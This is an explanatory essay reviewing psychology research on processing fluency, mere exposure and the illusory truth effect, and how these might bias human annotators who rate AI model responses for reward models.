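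People also bring their own naive theories. Pocheptsova, Labroo and Dhar (2010), in *When Products Feel Special*, showed 119 students an advertisement for a new cheese, printed in either a normal font or an embossed grey one that was hard to read. Students rated how likely they were to buy the cheese on a nine-point scale. When the text described an everyday cheese for quesadillas, the average was 5.45 with the easy font and 4.24 with the hard one. When it described a "decadent" gourmet cheese, the averages were 2.78 and 4.21. Pocheptsova and colleagues explain that difficulty makes a product seem uncommon, which is desirable in something for a special occasion.

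In another of their experiments, the advertisement stayed the same. Students first did a puzzle in which they found either words such as "common" and "daily" or words such as "unique" and "rare". Those who had found the everyday words rated the cheese higher when the advertisement was in the easy font, by 4.79 to 3.38. Those who had found the special words rated it higher in the hard font, by 4.80 to 4.05. The second difference wasn't statistically significant, even by the researchers' lenient one-sided test, and there were only 67 students across four groups, so the result is tentative.

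People can learn a new meaning for ease from feedback too. In 2007 Unkelbach trained people on statements that differed in how easy they were to read. Participants for whom the easy statements were mostly false later judged easy statements to be *less* true, the opposite of the usual result. This fits the view that people normally associate ease with truth because the two tend to go together in everyday life. An annotator may similarly start to distrust polish if a supervisor keeps finding errors in polished answers she approved.

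Beliefs about effort also vary between people. Winkielman and colleagues report an experiment in which participants chose between money and a mug they could get only by climbing stairs. Some participants valued the mug more when they had to climb further, some valued it less, and others valued it more with a little climbing but less with a lot. If annotators disagree this much about difficult prose, some of their preferences will cancel out in the reward model.

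### Correcting for ease

Discounting means disregarding how easy something feels to process after noticing that the feeling has an irrelevant source. Pocheptsova and colleagues tested this with 188 students and an advertisement for chocolate truffles. Students who thought truffles were for special occasions rated their likelihood of buying them at 4.08 on average with the normal font and 5.90 with a hard-to-read font. When the experimenters first warned that the font might make the text difficult to read, the average was 4.15, about the same as with the normal font. Students who didn't think of truffles as special gave similar ratings in all three conditions.

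Discounting can also reduce belief in repeated statements. Stump and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Stump and other co-authors, in which they gave some participants an irrelevant explanation for any changes in how they felt during the session. Those participants showed a significantly smaller illusory truth effect.

People who correct for an influence on their judgment have to guess how large it was, so they can correct too little or too much. In 2004, Oppenheimer found that people underestimated how common surnames were when the names belonged to famous people. A famous name comes to mind easily, which would normally make it seem common. But fame is such an obvious reason for the ease that people apparently discounted the ease more than they should have. The truffle and banner experiments don't show this overcorrection, since the corrected ratings ended up very close to those in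 the neutral conditions.

Suppose the unusual ear answer appears in pale grey type, and the guidelines tell the annotator that the font is irrelevant. If ease is a neutral experience that she needs to explain, the warning gives her the correct explanation. The font should then stop affecting her choice, or even lead her to favor the grey answer if she overcorrects.

If ease affects her choice through pleasure, the warning may not be enough. She knows why the answer was hard to read, but she may still be slightly irritated by it. The marketing researcher Angela Lee has argued that people are less likely to correct a spontaneous feeling than a conscious inference. In her 2001 experiment, participants counted triangles in patterns that appeared up to six times. They then chose which of two patterns they liked more, or which had more triangles. The more often a pattern had appeared, the more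 often participants chose it as the one they liked. When they judged the number of triangles, this trend broke down at six exposures, which Lee took as a sign of correction. Fang and colleagues object that the counting task resembled only the question about the number of triangles, so participants may have been more likely to recognise the repeated patterns when answering it. Their own banner experiment suggests that people can also correct liking when they have a specific reason to.

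If naive theories matter most, the effect of the warning depends on what the annotator already believed about difficulty. An annotator who associates difficulty with carelessness would rate the grey answer higher after the warning, while one who associates it with sophistication would rate the answer lower, as the students did with the truffles.

These corrections are unlikely to work on ease that the annotator doesn't feel. Winkielman and colleagues cite evidence that repeated faces look happier to people than new ones. If ease can change how a face looks, it might also make one answer seem better written than another. She would then have no separate feeling of ease to set aside.

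A warning about phrasing is also harder to follow than one about fonts. The annotator can easily imagine the grey answer in black type, but to discount the phrasing of "thins its air" she would have to imagine a plainer version and judge that. A general instruction not to let style influence her may work no better than the general caution about the music, which left almost all of the exposure effect in place.

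### When people don't want ease

A person's epistemic goals, or goals about what to know and believe, can also matter. Winkielman and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In the first, a person wants to reach or avoid certainty, whatever the conclusion. A traveller who needs to find a train will be satisfied with any clear platform number, while a viewer who enjoys ambiguous films may be disappointed by one that is easy to follow. The second kind concerns a particular conclusion. For example, a voter may dislike a political message more if it makes an unwelcome argument clearly. Winkielman and colleagues' claims about this second kind are mostly hypotheses for future research, although they cite a related finding that people evaluate a face more negatively when it is more typical of an undesirable category.

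Hansen and Topolinski found in 2011 that people put in an exploratory frame of mind preferred unusual patterns to typical ones, while a control group did not. Other researchers have found a similar shift toward novelty among people in a good mood and consumers who want to be unique.

An instruction to pick the more *creative* response could have the same effect. It gives the annotator a reason to value the unexpected, and she may believe that creative writing takes more effort to read. She would then hold the phrase "the air pressure in the cabin drops" against the familiar answer, because it reads like something she has seen before. Ease would lower her evaluation instead of raising it.

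The instruction might not work so well, because if ease is pleasant in itself, the familiar answer still has some appeal that the instruction has to outweigh. Much also depends on what the annotator thinks creativity is. If she is looking for an inventive way to explain air pressure, unusual wording could keep her from noticing that both answers contain the same three steps. She could also mistake an awkward sentence for an original one because it is hard to read. The experiments on novelty used patterns and consumer goods, so they don't show how far such an instruction would change judgments of model responses.

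The traveller with sore ears just wants a clear answer quickly. On ordinary factual questions like his, the response that best fits the annotator's goals would usually also be the one that is pleasantly easy to read.

### Is there anything to discount?

In the experiments on discounting, the ease or difficulty came from something unrelated to the object, such as a grey font, which doesn't change the taste of a truffle. But the ease of the familiar ear answer comes from its wording, which is part of what the annotator has to judge. She would be right to attribute the ease to the answer, because there is no outside cause such as a headache or headphones.

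When the guidelines reward clarity, discounting how easily a response reads would make her judge clarity less accurately. She might also overcorrect, for example after a warning about polished but empty answers, and mark down a good response because it reads smoothly.

If a rater knows that the familiar answer feels easy because of its wording but still wrongly marks it as more accurate, she has given that ease too much weight as a cue to accuracy. Telling her where the ease comes from wouldn't help much, because she already knows. It would probably help more to have her check the facts or rate accuracy and clarity separately.

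Some of the ease may still come from outside the answer. Suppose the annotator has already read two hundred responses that week, and many of them used the same stock phrases. Those phrases are now easier for her to read than for the traveller, who reads only one answer. She should discount this extra ease, because it comes from her job and doesn't indicate how clear the answer will be to him. But she experiences it together with the ease that comes from good writing, and she has no obvious way to tell how much is due to her own reading history.

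## Repeated exposure and liking

An annotator who has read two hundred responses full of the same stock phrases may start to like those phrases, in addition to reading them faster. This increase in liking would be a mere exposure effect. Most experiments on the effect have used things people had never seen before, such as invented words and foreign characters. But the annotator has already seen most ordinary phrases many times, and she rarely reads the same response twice. Whether the effect applies to her depends on how liking changes with more exposures, and on whether liking for one text extends to others in the same style.

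### Zajonc's experiments

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that people come to like something better simply because they perceive it repeatedly. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In 82% of the pairs, the word most students chose was also the more common one in print. "Better" appeared about five times as often as "worse". This pattern could also arise because people write more about pleasant things, so Zajonc then ran experiments in which he controlled the number of exposures.

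In one of Zajonc's experiments, 72 students learned to pronounce seven-letter words presented as Turkish. Each student saw a word on a card for about two seconds, heard the experimenter say it and repeated it. Two words appeared once, two appeared twice, two appeared 5 times, two appeared 10 times and two appeared 25 times. The student then guessed how good or bad the meanings of these ten words and two unseen words were, using a seven-point scale. Zajonc rotated the words, so a word that one student saw 25 times was new to another. Each of the twelve words received a higher average rating from students who had seen it at least five times than from students who had seen it no more than twice.

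The repeated words might have seemed better because students had learned to say them. Words that were easier to pronounce tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.46). Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-style characters, which students only looked at, and found the effect for eleven of the twelve. Finally, he showed students yearbook photographs of men and asked how much they might like each man. More exposures increased liking for nine of the twelve photographs.

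Average ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. On a logarithmic curve, going from one exposure to two adds as much liking as going from 100 to 200. Zajonc used this to explain why Amster and Glasman had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words up to ten times. If someone has already met a word 1,000 times, ten more encounters increase the total by 1%. He also noted that in earlier research, repetition had changed attitudes more toward unfamiliar music and paintings than toward familiar ones.

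### From rising liking to an inverted U

In 1989 Robert Bornstein combined the results of roughly 200 experiments from the two decades after Zajonc's monograph. The average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, which corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.54. At that size, a randomly chosen previously presented item would get a higher liking rating than a randomly chosen new one about 65% of the time.

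Simply Psychology's reference article *Mere Exposure Effect* reports that Bornstein found larger effects of repetition when the stimuli were complex, new at the start, and shown very briefly. These findings come mostly from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too. The average effect may also be too high if researchers were less likely to publish experiments that found no effect.

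Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, examined the shape of the relationship more closely. They took 268 curves from 81 articles and estimated two things for them: how steeply liking rose at first, and how much the curve bent. In a simple version of such a model, liking after $n$ exposures is

$$L(n) = a + bn - cn^2,$$

where $a$ is liking without exposure, $b$ is the initial rise per exposure, and $c$ is the strength of the bend. Liking peaks at $n = b/2c$. If $b$ were 0.04 and $c$ were 0.001, liking would peak at 20 exposures, 0.4 points above its starting level, and would be back where it began after 40.

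Montoya and colleagues found that the curve relating liking to exposure was an inverted U, with a positive slope and a downward bend. Their result conflicts with Zajonc's logarithmic curve, which flattens but never falls. However, a downward bend doesn't prove that liking declines, because a curve that only levels off also bends downward. The data show a decline only if liking passes its peak within the range of exposures that researchers tested.

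The inverted U appeared for all kinds of visual stimuli, but not for sounds. It appeared whether researchers repeated one item in succession or mixed it with others, and when participants gave their ratings after seeing everything. It also appeared when each exposure lasted under ten seconds or over a minute. An annotator reads a stock phrase in a second or two, well under the ten-second limit, but takes about eleven seconds to read one of the ear answers, just over it. Montoya and colleagues concluded that no existing theory adequately explains these patterns.

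The number of exposures at which liking peaks depends on the stimulus. According to *Headlines win elections* (2023), researchers have usually found reliable effects with about ten presentations, and reversals for some kinds of stimuli with 30 or more. The study's experiments used fictitious news media and included 40 presentations. Earlier meta-analytic evidence had suggested particularly small effects at that number, but exposure still changed how people voted. An annotator could easily see a stock phrase 30 times in a few days, but these experiments don't establish that she would be tired of it by then.

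### What delays boredom

A common explanation for the inverted U combines two processes. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes how people first learn that a new thing is harmless, which makes them like it more, and then become bored with it. People learn simple things faster, so they should tire of them sooner. In 1960s research on music, listeners reacted less favourably to a simple tune as it was repeated, but repetition could still make them like a complex piece more.

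If this account also holds for prose, the annotator should tire of the opening "Great question!" well before she tires of an explanation of cabin pressure. The opening is short and always the same, while each explanation gives her something new to work out.

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne found in 1970 that the pleasantness of frequently shown items declined faster when he repeated them without interruption than when he mixed them with others. Montoya and colleagues found that liking rose and then fell under both arrangements, so mixing may postpone the decline without preventing it. An annotator's work has elements of both arrangements. Her prompts vary in topic, but she reads two responses to each prompt one after the other, and these may well share a phrase or a layout.

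Close attention can also make liking decline sooner. In *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner varied how closely people listened to music. When people listened incidentally, they gave higher ratings to pieces they had heard more often. When they concentrated on the most realistic music, their liking rose and then fell with repeated exposure. Annotation requires concentration, so it is more like focused listening, but Montoya and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about applying findings on sound to text.

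The effect of repetition also depends on how much people like something to begin with. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant with repetition, but unpleasant and very pleasant ones didn't change. In a conference poster, *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*, Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran (2019) reported that exposure reduced liking for negative images.

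An annotator probably finds most phrases in a model's response neutral or mildly pleasant, so she could come to like them more with repetition. If a phrase irritated her the first time, repetition may never make her like it more, and each repeat could irritate her further.

### Does it help not to notice?

In 1980 William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular shapes for about a millisecond each, too briefly to identify. They then showed participants pairs of shapes, one old and one new. According to Simply Psychology, participants recognised the old shape about 50% of the time, which is chance, but preferred it about 60% of the time.

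Bornstein's meta-analysis suggested that exposure increases liking substantially more when people perceive the stimuli without awareness. In *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*, Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992) tested this by comparing five-millisecond exposures with longer ones, and also found larger effects for stimuli people hadn't noticed. Misattribution would explain this, since people who don't remember seeing a shape have no reason to discount how easy it is to process when they judge how much they like it.

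Later experiments have cast doubt on the idea that exposure increases liking without awareness. Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, ran three experiments and couldn't reproduce the effect for stimuli that people failed to recognise. de Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, used a more controlled method called continuous flash suppression, in which a rapidly changing pattern shown to one eye hides a picture shown to the other. This let them hide a picture for a set time instead of flashing it briefly. They also checked on every trial whether participants had been aware of the picture. In both experiments, exposure increased liking only when they had been.

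Other evidence suggests that thinking about a stimulus strengthens the effect. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports six experiments in which people came to like repeated letters, invented words and abstract images more when they mentally rehearsed them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people like repeated things only because they overlook the repetition. Stafford and Grimes (2012) used logos for products that never launched, so no participant could have seen them before. They concluded that memory enhances the effect.

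The annotator sees every response clearly, so de Zilva and colleagues' results don't count against an effect on her. But she can read "the air pressure in the cabin drops" with full attention and not realise that it is the fifth time that week. A 1977 experiment by Moreland and Zajonc is closer to this situation. People saw Japanese characters up to 27 times, then rated how much they liked each one and how confident they were that they had seen it. The number of exposures predicted liking even after the researchers accounted for confidence, whereas confidence did not predict liking.

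### Four experiments that found no effect

The strongest recent evidence against a general mere exposure effect comes from research on faces, one of the materials Zajonc used. Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022), in *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults*, hoped to help older people settle into care homes by showing them photographs of staff and residents in advance. They expected a mere exposure effect in younger adults and a larger one in older adults.

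Four online experiments each began with 50 older and 50 younger adults, and between 92 and 96 people remained in each after exclusions. Participants first saw 24 faces with neutral expressions and pressed a key to say whether each was male or female. In three of the experiments, each face appeared three, five or seven times, for a tenth of a second, half a second or a full second depending on the experiment. In the other, each face appeared once or three times, for a second. After a five-to-ten-minute questionnaire, participants saw the same 24 faces and 24 new ones, and rated how much they would like each person on a scale from 1 to 5.

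Repetition didn't significantly increase liking in any of the experiments. Chow and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 16 to 79 times as likely under the hypothesis that repetition had no overall effect as under the alternative. The evidence was weaker in some subgroups, with a ratio of only 1.76 for the younger adults in the third experiment.

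The test statistics imply that the number of exposures accounted for about 12% of the variation within people's ratings in Zajonc's experiment with photographs, but for less than 1% in each of these four experiments. However, Zajonc showed some of his photographs 25 times, while Chow and colleagues stopped at seven exposures.

Chow and colleagues considered several explanations for their result. Because faces matter socially, some participants may have been reluctant to rate one stranger as more likable than another for no reason. Most participants noticed that faces repeated, which could have led them to discount the familiarity, but earlier researchers had found the effect in older adults who recognised the stimuli. Online testing seems an unlikely cause, since most participants performed well on the male-or-female task, and excluding those who did poorly didn't change the result. The ratings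 could also detect other preferences, since participants in both age groups generally preferred younger faces to older ones, as in previous research.

Another possibility is a decline effect, in which a published finding shrinks as researchers test it on more varied people. Chow and colleagues also suggest that the effect may have weakened because so many people have heard of it. They didn't preregister their hypotheses or analysis, but this is less of a concern for a null result, because a flexible analysis usually makes it easier to find an effect.

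Other recent results are mixed. Chow and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Pugnaghi and others that found no effect in a large sample. They also cite Inoue and others (2018), who found none in one of four experiments, and Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), who found none in one of five and emphasise exposure relative to competing stimuli. Together, these results suggest that the effect is real in some conditions but less dependable than Bornstein's average implied, and that a few brief repetitions may have no effect.

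Chow and colleagues mention that small changes in context between exposure and rating can eliminate the mere exposure effect for faces. An annotator sees a stock phrase in a different context nearly every time she reads it, such as an answer about ears and later one about tax law. If context matters as much for phrases as for faces, she may come to like them more slowly than repetition alone would predict.

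### From an item to a style

The mere exposure effect would matter little for annotation if it applied only to identical items, because two responses rarely match word for word. Gordon and Holyoak (1983), in *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*, tested whether liking extends to new items with the same structure. In one experiment, people repeatedly viewed letter strings that followed a complex set of rules. A much simpler set might require every string to start with T and never contain two Xs in a row. People later also gave more favourable ratings to new strings that followed the rules. In a second experiment, liking again extended to new items that resembled the exposed ones in abstract ways.

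A writing style is similar in some respects to the pattern behind a set of letter strings. An annotator may never have seen a particular answer, but she may have seen dozens that open by restating the question, give three bullet points and end by offering further help. If the findings on letter strings extend to writing, she could come to like a new answer because it follows this pattern, even if she has never consciously noticed the pattern.

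In a 2000 study, Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc flashed character-like symbols for five milliseconds each. One group saw 25 symbols once each, and another saw five symbols five times each. According to Simply Psychology, repetition improved people's general mood, and they then gave higher ratings even to unrelated images they had never seen.

The difference between these two kinds of transfer matters when an annotator compares responses. A better mood should make both ear answers seem slightly better, so it wouldn't affect which one she chooses. Liking for a learned structure would help only the answer that has it. If she scored one response at a time, either kind of transfer could raise the score.

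Evidence on the structure of real sentences is closer to the annotator's task. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* reports three experiments in which people repeatedly judged how well-formed sentences were. Ratings rose early by about half a point on a seven-point scale, then stayed level, clearly below the maximum. Mere exposure is one possible explanation. Others are that people remembered the rating they usually gave to that type of sentence, or settled into a fixed pattern of responding. Higher ratings also don't necessarily mean that people liked the sentences more.

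Even so, the result suggests that exposure needn't favour conventional writing. If a model often wrote sentences like "a climbing cabin thins its air", its annotators might find them less odd after reading a few dozen. Typicality bias would favour wording that is common in a *base model's* training text, whereas repeated exposure during annotation would favour whatever the model under evaluation writes often. Both effects favour the same wording when the model's habits are conventional, but a model may have habits that are rare in other writing.

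People can also tire of a category. In an experiment from *Changing the Tune*, listeners heard music expressing a particular emotion one, two, four or eight times. They liked music with that emotion less as the number of presentations rose, while their liking for music with a contrasting emotion showed no such trend. After one or two presentations they liked both about equally, but after eight they liked the contrasting music significantly more. An annotator who has read many answers in the same cheerful tone might similarly welcome a drier one.

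### What repetition predicts for an annotator

Suppose the annotator reads 200 responses in a week and a particular feature appears in a quarter of them, giving her 50 more encounters with it. On Zajonc's logarithmic curve, each doubling of her total encounters adds the same amount of liking, so the effect of those 50 depends on how often she had met the feature before. The starting numbers below are invented to illustrate how much that earlier exposure matters.

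| Feature | Encounters before the job | Encounters after one week | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common word, such as "pressure" | 10,000 | 10,050 | 0.007 |
| A stock phrase of ordinary English | 1,000 | 1,050 | 0.07 |
| An uncommon phrase that the model favours | 10 | 60 | 2.6 |
| A layout that only this model uses | 1 | 51 | 5.7 |

The week's reading should barely change how much she likes ordinary English. Any preference she has for "the air pressure in the cabin drops" over "thins its air" would have to come mostly from what she read before she took the job. Mere exposure could have contributed, but ordinary reading involves more than exposure. She met those words in useful explanations and good stories as well as in dull ones, and she may like them because some of that writing was useful or good.

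Exposure at work should matter most for the model's own habits, such as the phrases and layouts in the last two rows. But after 50 encounters, liking for some stimuli has already started to fall. A new annotator might plausibly warm to the model's style at first and later tire of it, sooner for short fixed expressions than for longer explanations. How long either change takes is unknown, because the experiments used letters, faces, music and single sentences instead of full responses.

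Both changes affect her choice only when one response has more of the familiar style than the other. If both open with "Great question!" and use the same layout, her fondness or boredom applies equally to both. Responses from the same model will often be alike in this way. Exposure would have more influence when a developer compares the model with a different one, or when one response departs from the model's usual habits.

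Developers could look for effects of repeated exposure in preference data that record the order of each annotator's judgments. If liking grows with exposure, annotators should choose responses with the model's habitual phrases increasingly often over their first few dozen comparisons. If boredom follows, that preference should later weaken or reverse. If annotators already prefer conventional wording in their first comparisons, that preference would have to come from something other than repetition on the job.

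## Repetition and belief

Repetition can change what people believe as well as what they like. An annotator who has read in four answers that swallowing opens the tube behind the eardrum may accept the claim in a fifth partly because repetition has made it sound right. This would be an illusory truth effect, and it matters because accuracy is one of the qualities she has to judge.

### The standard experiment

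Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the illusory truth effect in 1977. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes their experiment. People rated the truth of plausible statements in three separate sessions. Some statements were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials". In the second and third sessions, half the statements had appeared before. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from each session to the next, as much for false statements as for true ones.

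Later experiments mostly follow one design. In an exposure phase, people read a list of statements and perform a task such as rating how interesting each one is. They then judge the truth of a list that mixes repeated and new statements, either immediately or up to several months later. Researchers usually choose statements whose truth few people know. They also vary which statements are repeated for different participants, as Zajonc did with his words. Repetition adds no evidence, so if people rate the repeated statements as truer on average, the repetition itself must be responsible.

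This comparison of repeated with new statements is called the between-items measure. The within-items measure compares people's ratings of the same statement the first and second time they see it. In 2010 Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke combined 51 studies and estimated an effect size d of 0.50 between items and 0.39 within items. The within-items measure requires people to judge a statement's truth when they first read it. That could explain part of the gap, since newer evidence links doing so to a much weaker effect.

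### How large the effect is

The newer evidence comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They included only between-items comparisons from experiments in which people had encountered each repeated statement once before the test.

Less precise studies tended to report larger effects, and few of them reported no effect. This pattern suggests that some small studies with disappointing results never appeared. To correct for it, Ye and colleagues fitted a line of the form

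$$g_i = b_0 + b_1\,SE_i^2,$$

where $g_i$ is an effect size (d with a small adjustment for sample size) and $SE_i$ is its standard error. The intercept $b_0$ is the effect the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. It was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The average before correction was higher, though the article plots it on a graph without stating the number.

The data behind this estimate have large gaps. Ye and colleagues had to fill in missing standard deviations for 136 of the effect sizes, and the correlation between people's ratings of repeated and new statements for 282. The corrected estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on their assumptions about the missing values. Henderson, Westwood and Simons had also planned a meta-analysis but gave it up because of gaps like these. They decided that no valid estimate was possible for the whole literature,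 and instead catalogued the studies in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (2021).

The effect also varies widely between experiments. After accounting for sampling error, the effect sizes in Ye and colleagues' analysis have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect, so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation. The size of the effect depended most on cues about whether a statement was true, then on what people did when they first encountered it.

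| Condition | Average effect (g) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| People judged its truth at first exposure | 0.10 | 78 |
| People did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
| People only read or listened | 0.47 | 73 |
| A cue at first exposure indicated that it was false | −0.18 | 40 |
| No cue | 0.43 | 287 |
| A cue indicated that it was true | 0.70 | 33 |
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 309 |
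| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |

These averages don't adjust for other differences between the experiments. But when Ye and colleagues adjusted for the other factors, the effects of an early truth judgment and of a cue that a statement was false remained. In the experiments with such cues, people on average believed repeated statements less than new ones. The type of cue may matter. Telling people afterwards that a statement was false had a strong effect, while labels such as "disputed" had no reliable effect, but each result comes from only a handful of effect sizes.

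The effect of repetition on belief didn't detectably depend on whether statements were true or false, whether the study took place online or in the laboratory, or whether people answered on a rating scale or a simple true-or-false question. Rewording a statement between exposure and test didn't significantly change the effect either. The average effect was higher for reworded statements (0.63) than for exact repetition (0.36), but only 16 effect sizes involved rewording.

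### More repetitions

Hassan and Barber studied how repeating a statement many times affects whether people believe it. In their second experiment, 57 American adults saw trivia statements for four seconds at a time and rated how interesting they were. Each statement appeared 1, 9, 18 or 27 times. A week later, the participants rated the truth of these statements and of new ones on a six-point scale. The average ratings were 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 after one exposure, 4.78 after nine, 4.72 after 18 and 4.87 after 27. The first exposure raised the average by 0.62 points, about as much as the next 26 combined (0.61).

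Hassan and Barber's first experiment, with 51 people and up to nine exposures, had a similar result. They conclude that belief grows with the logarithm of the number of exposures, and a logarithmic curve fit better than a straight line in both experiments. But the first exposure had a larger effect than such a curve implies. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, they added one to each count, so going from no exposures to one is a single doubling and going from none to 27 is 4.8 doublings. If every doubling had added 0.62 points, the average after 27 exposures would have been 6.6, above the scale's maximum of 6.

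Belief showed no clear decline within 27 exposures. Hassan and Barber point out that liking may not peak until about 62 exposures, so belief could still decline later. The participants may also have been unusually patient. The first session of the second experiment lasted over an hour, and 151 people had originally agreed to take part.

### Longer delays

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, followed the same people for a month. They first tested 240 trivia statements and kept the 64 true and 64 false ones that people were least sure about, such as the false statement "A galactic year takes 2500 terrestrial years". In the main experiment, adults in the UK sorted 64 statements by topic. They then rated 16 of these and 16 new ones for truth on a seven-point scale, and rated different sets of 16 old and 16 new statements after a day, a week and a month. The analysis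 included 567 people.

| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference | Chance that a random repeated statement gets a higher rating than a random new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 63% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 58% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 56% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, on the assumption that ratings roughly follow a bell curve. The standard deviations are about 1.4 points, which is typical of single ratings. Many papers instead report the standard deviation of people's averages over many statements. Averages vary much less than single ratings, so the same difference in points produces a larger d. An annotator deciding whether to believe one claim makes a single judgment, so the percentages in the table are more relevant to her than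 those larger values of d.

Both meta-analyses found little relationship between delay and the size of the effect. But they mostly compared different experiments, with different statements and tasks, whereas Henderson and colleagues tested the same people at each delay and registered their plan in advance. Their evidence that the effect fades is therefore stronger, although the rate may depend on the task. A week after a single exposure, Hassan and Barber's participants, who had rated how interesting the statements were, still showed an effect of 0.5 to 0.6 points.

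Most people show the effect. In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, 85% of participants gave repeated statements a higher average rating. In *The truth revisited*, Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020) reanalysed 38,904 judgments by 1,105 people and found a minority who reliably believed repeated statements less than new ones.

### Does knowing better help?

Repetition can make false statements seem truer even to people who know the right answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*. They included statements that contradicted what people knew, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard", and later tested whether participants knew the right answers. Researchers had long assumed that repetition affected belief only when people didn't know the answer.

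Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of how people reach a judgment. In both, $K$ is the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, $F$ is the probability that ease of processing leads her to answer "true", and $G$ is the probability that she guesses "true" if she has nothing else to go on. The models differ in which comes first, ease or knowledge. If ease comes first, the probability that she accepts a false statement is

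$$F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G.$$

If knowledge comes first, ease matters only when she fails to retrieve the answer, and the probability is

$$(1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G].$$

Suppose she retrieves the answer 90% of the time and guesses "true" half the time, and repetition raises $F$ from 0.2 to 0.4. Her chance of accepting the falsehood then rises from 24% to 43% in the ease-first model, and from 6% to 7% in the knowledge-first model. The ease-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better. They called this knowledge neglect, a failure to use knowledge that people have.

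*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this explanation. The original knowledge-first model couldn't separate ease from guessing, because both lead to the same answers. It also assumed that people reject false statements as easily as they confirm true ones. But a true statement matches what is in memory, whereas rejecting a false one requires retrieving the right fact and noticing the conflict. With both problems fixed, the knowledge-first model fitted seven earlier data sets about as well as the ease-first model, so those data couldn't establish whether knowledge or ease comes first.

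In one of the paper's two new experiments, 198 people judged true statements, plausible false ones and obviously implausible false ones. The effect of repetition, in standard deviations of the difference scores, was 0.37 for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible false ones and 0.17 for the implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, and the ease-first model fitted them poorly.

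In the other experiment, 126 students read a hint before each statement. For example, "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not" came before a claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. Helpful hints made the students much more accurate, but repetition had about the same effect whether the hints were helpful or irrelevant. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the other model, but it did not fit well.

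These results are consistent with Fazio and colleagues' basic finding, because repetition still slightly increased belief in the implausible statements. But they weaken the claim that people regularly rely on ease of processing while ignoring what they know. A simpler explanation for the smaller effect on implausible statements may be that when nearly everyone already answers "false", the same change in confidence changes fewer answers. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *New Preprint on Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, also note how much the comparison between the two models depends on additional assumptions.

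If people usually draw on what they know before they rely on familiarity, an annotator who remembers how pressure changes during a flight should rarely accept a false explanation just because she has seen it before. She is more at risk from claims she can't check from memory, which are common in a model's answers on specialist subjects.

### Why repetition makes a statement seem true

One explanation is that people recognize a statement, or think they do, and treat this as support for it. Some evidence suggests that believing a statement is a repeat matters more than whether it is one. A related explanation is that people remember the statement but forget that they read it in a psychology experiment, so they credit it to a more reliable source. If so, the effect should grow over time as they forget the source, but Henderson and colleagues found that it shrank.

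The most common explanation is processing fluency. Repeated statements are easier to process, and people have learned that statements that are easy to process are more likely to be true. This explanation fits the decline with delay, because the extra ease should fade. The decline fits less well with the idea that people discount ease once they notice that it comes from repetition. Repetition should be most obvious immediately after exposure, yet that was when Henderson and colleagues found the largest effect.

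Unkelbach and Rom proposed a third explanation, the referential theory, in 2017. It holds that a statement seems true when the things it refers to are linked coherently in memory. Most people already link "student" and "teacher" strongly, but not "sailor" and "secretary". Reading a statement strengthens the links between its parts, so they fit together better the next time. The theory is compatible with fluency, because coherent links also make a statement easier to process.

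Under the theory, repetition increases belief only if the statement also keeps the same meaning. According to Ye and colleagues, Udry and Barber argued in 2023 that repeating the same elements doesn't increase belief if the new relationship between them conflicts with the earlier one. Someone who has read that swallowing opens the tube behind the eardrum should therefore be no more likely to believe that swallowing *closes* it, even though nearly every word is familiar.

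In 1999 Reber and Schwarz varied the colour contrast between statements and their background without repeating any of the statements. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easier to read. This is direct evidence for fluency, and links in memory can't easily explain it, because the contrast gave people nothing to recognise and no new links between ideas.

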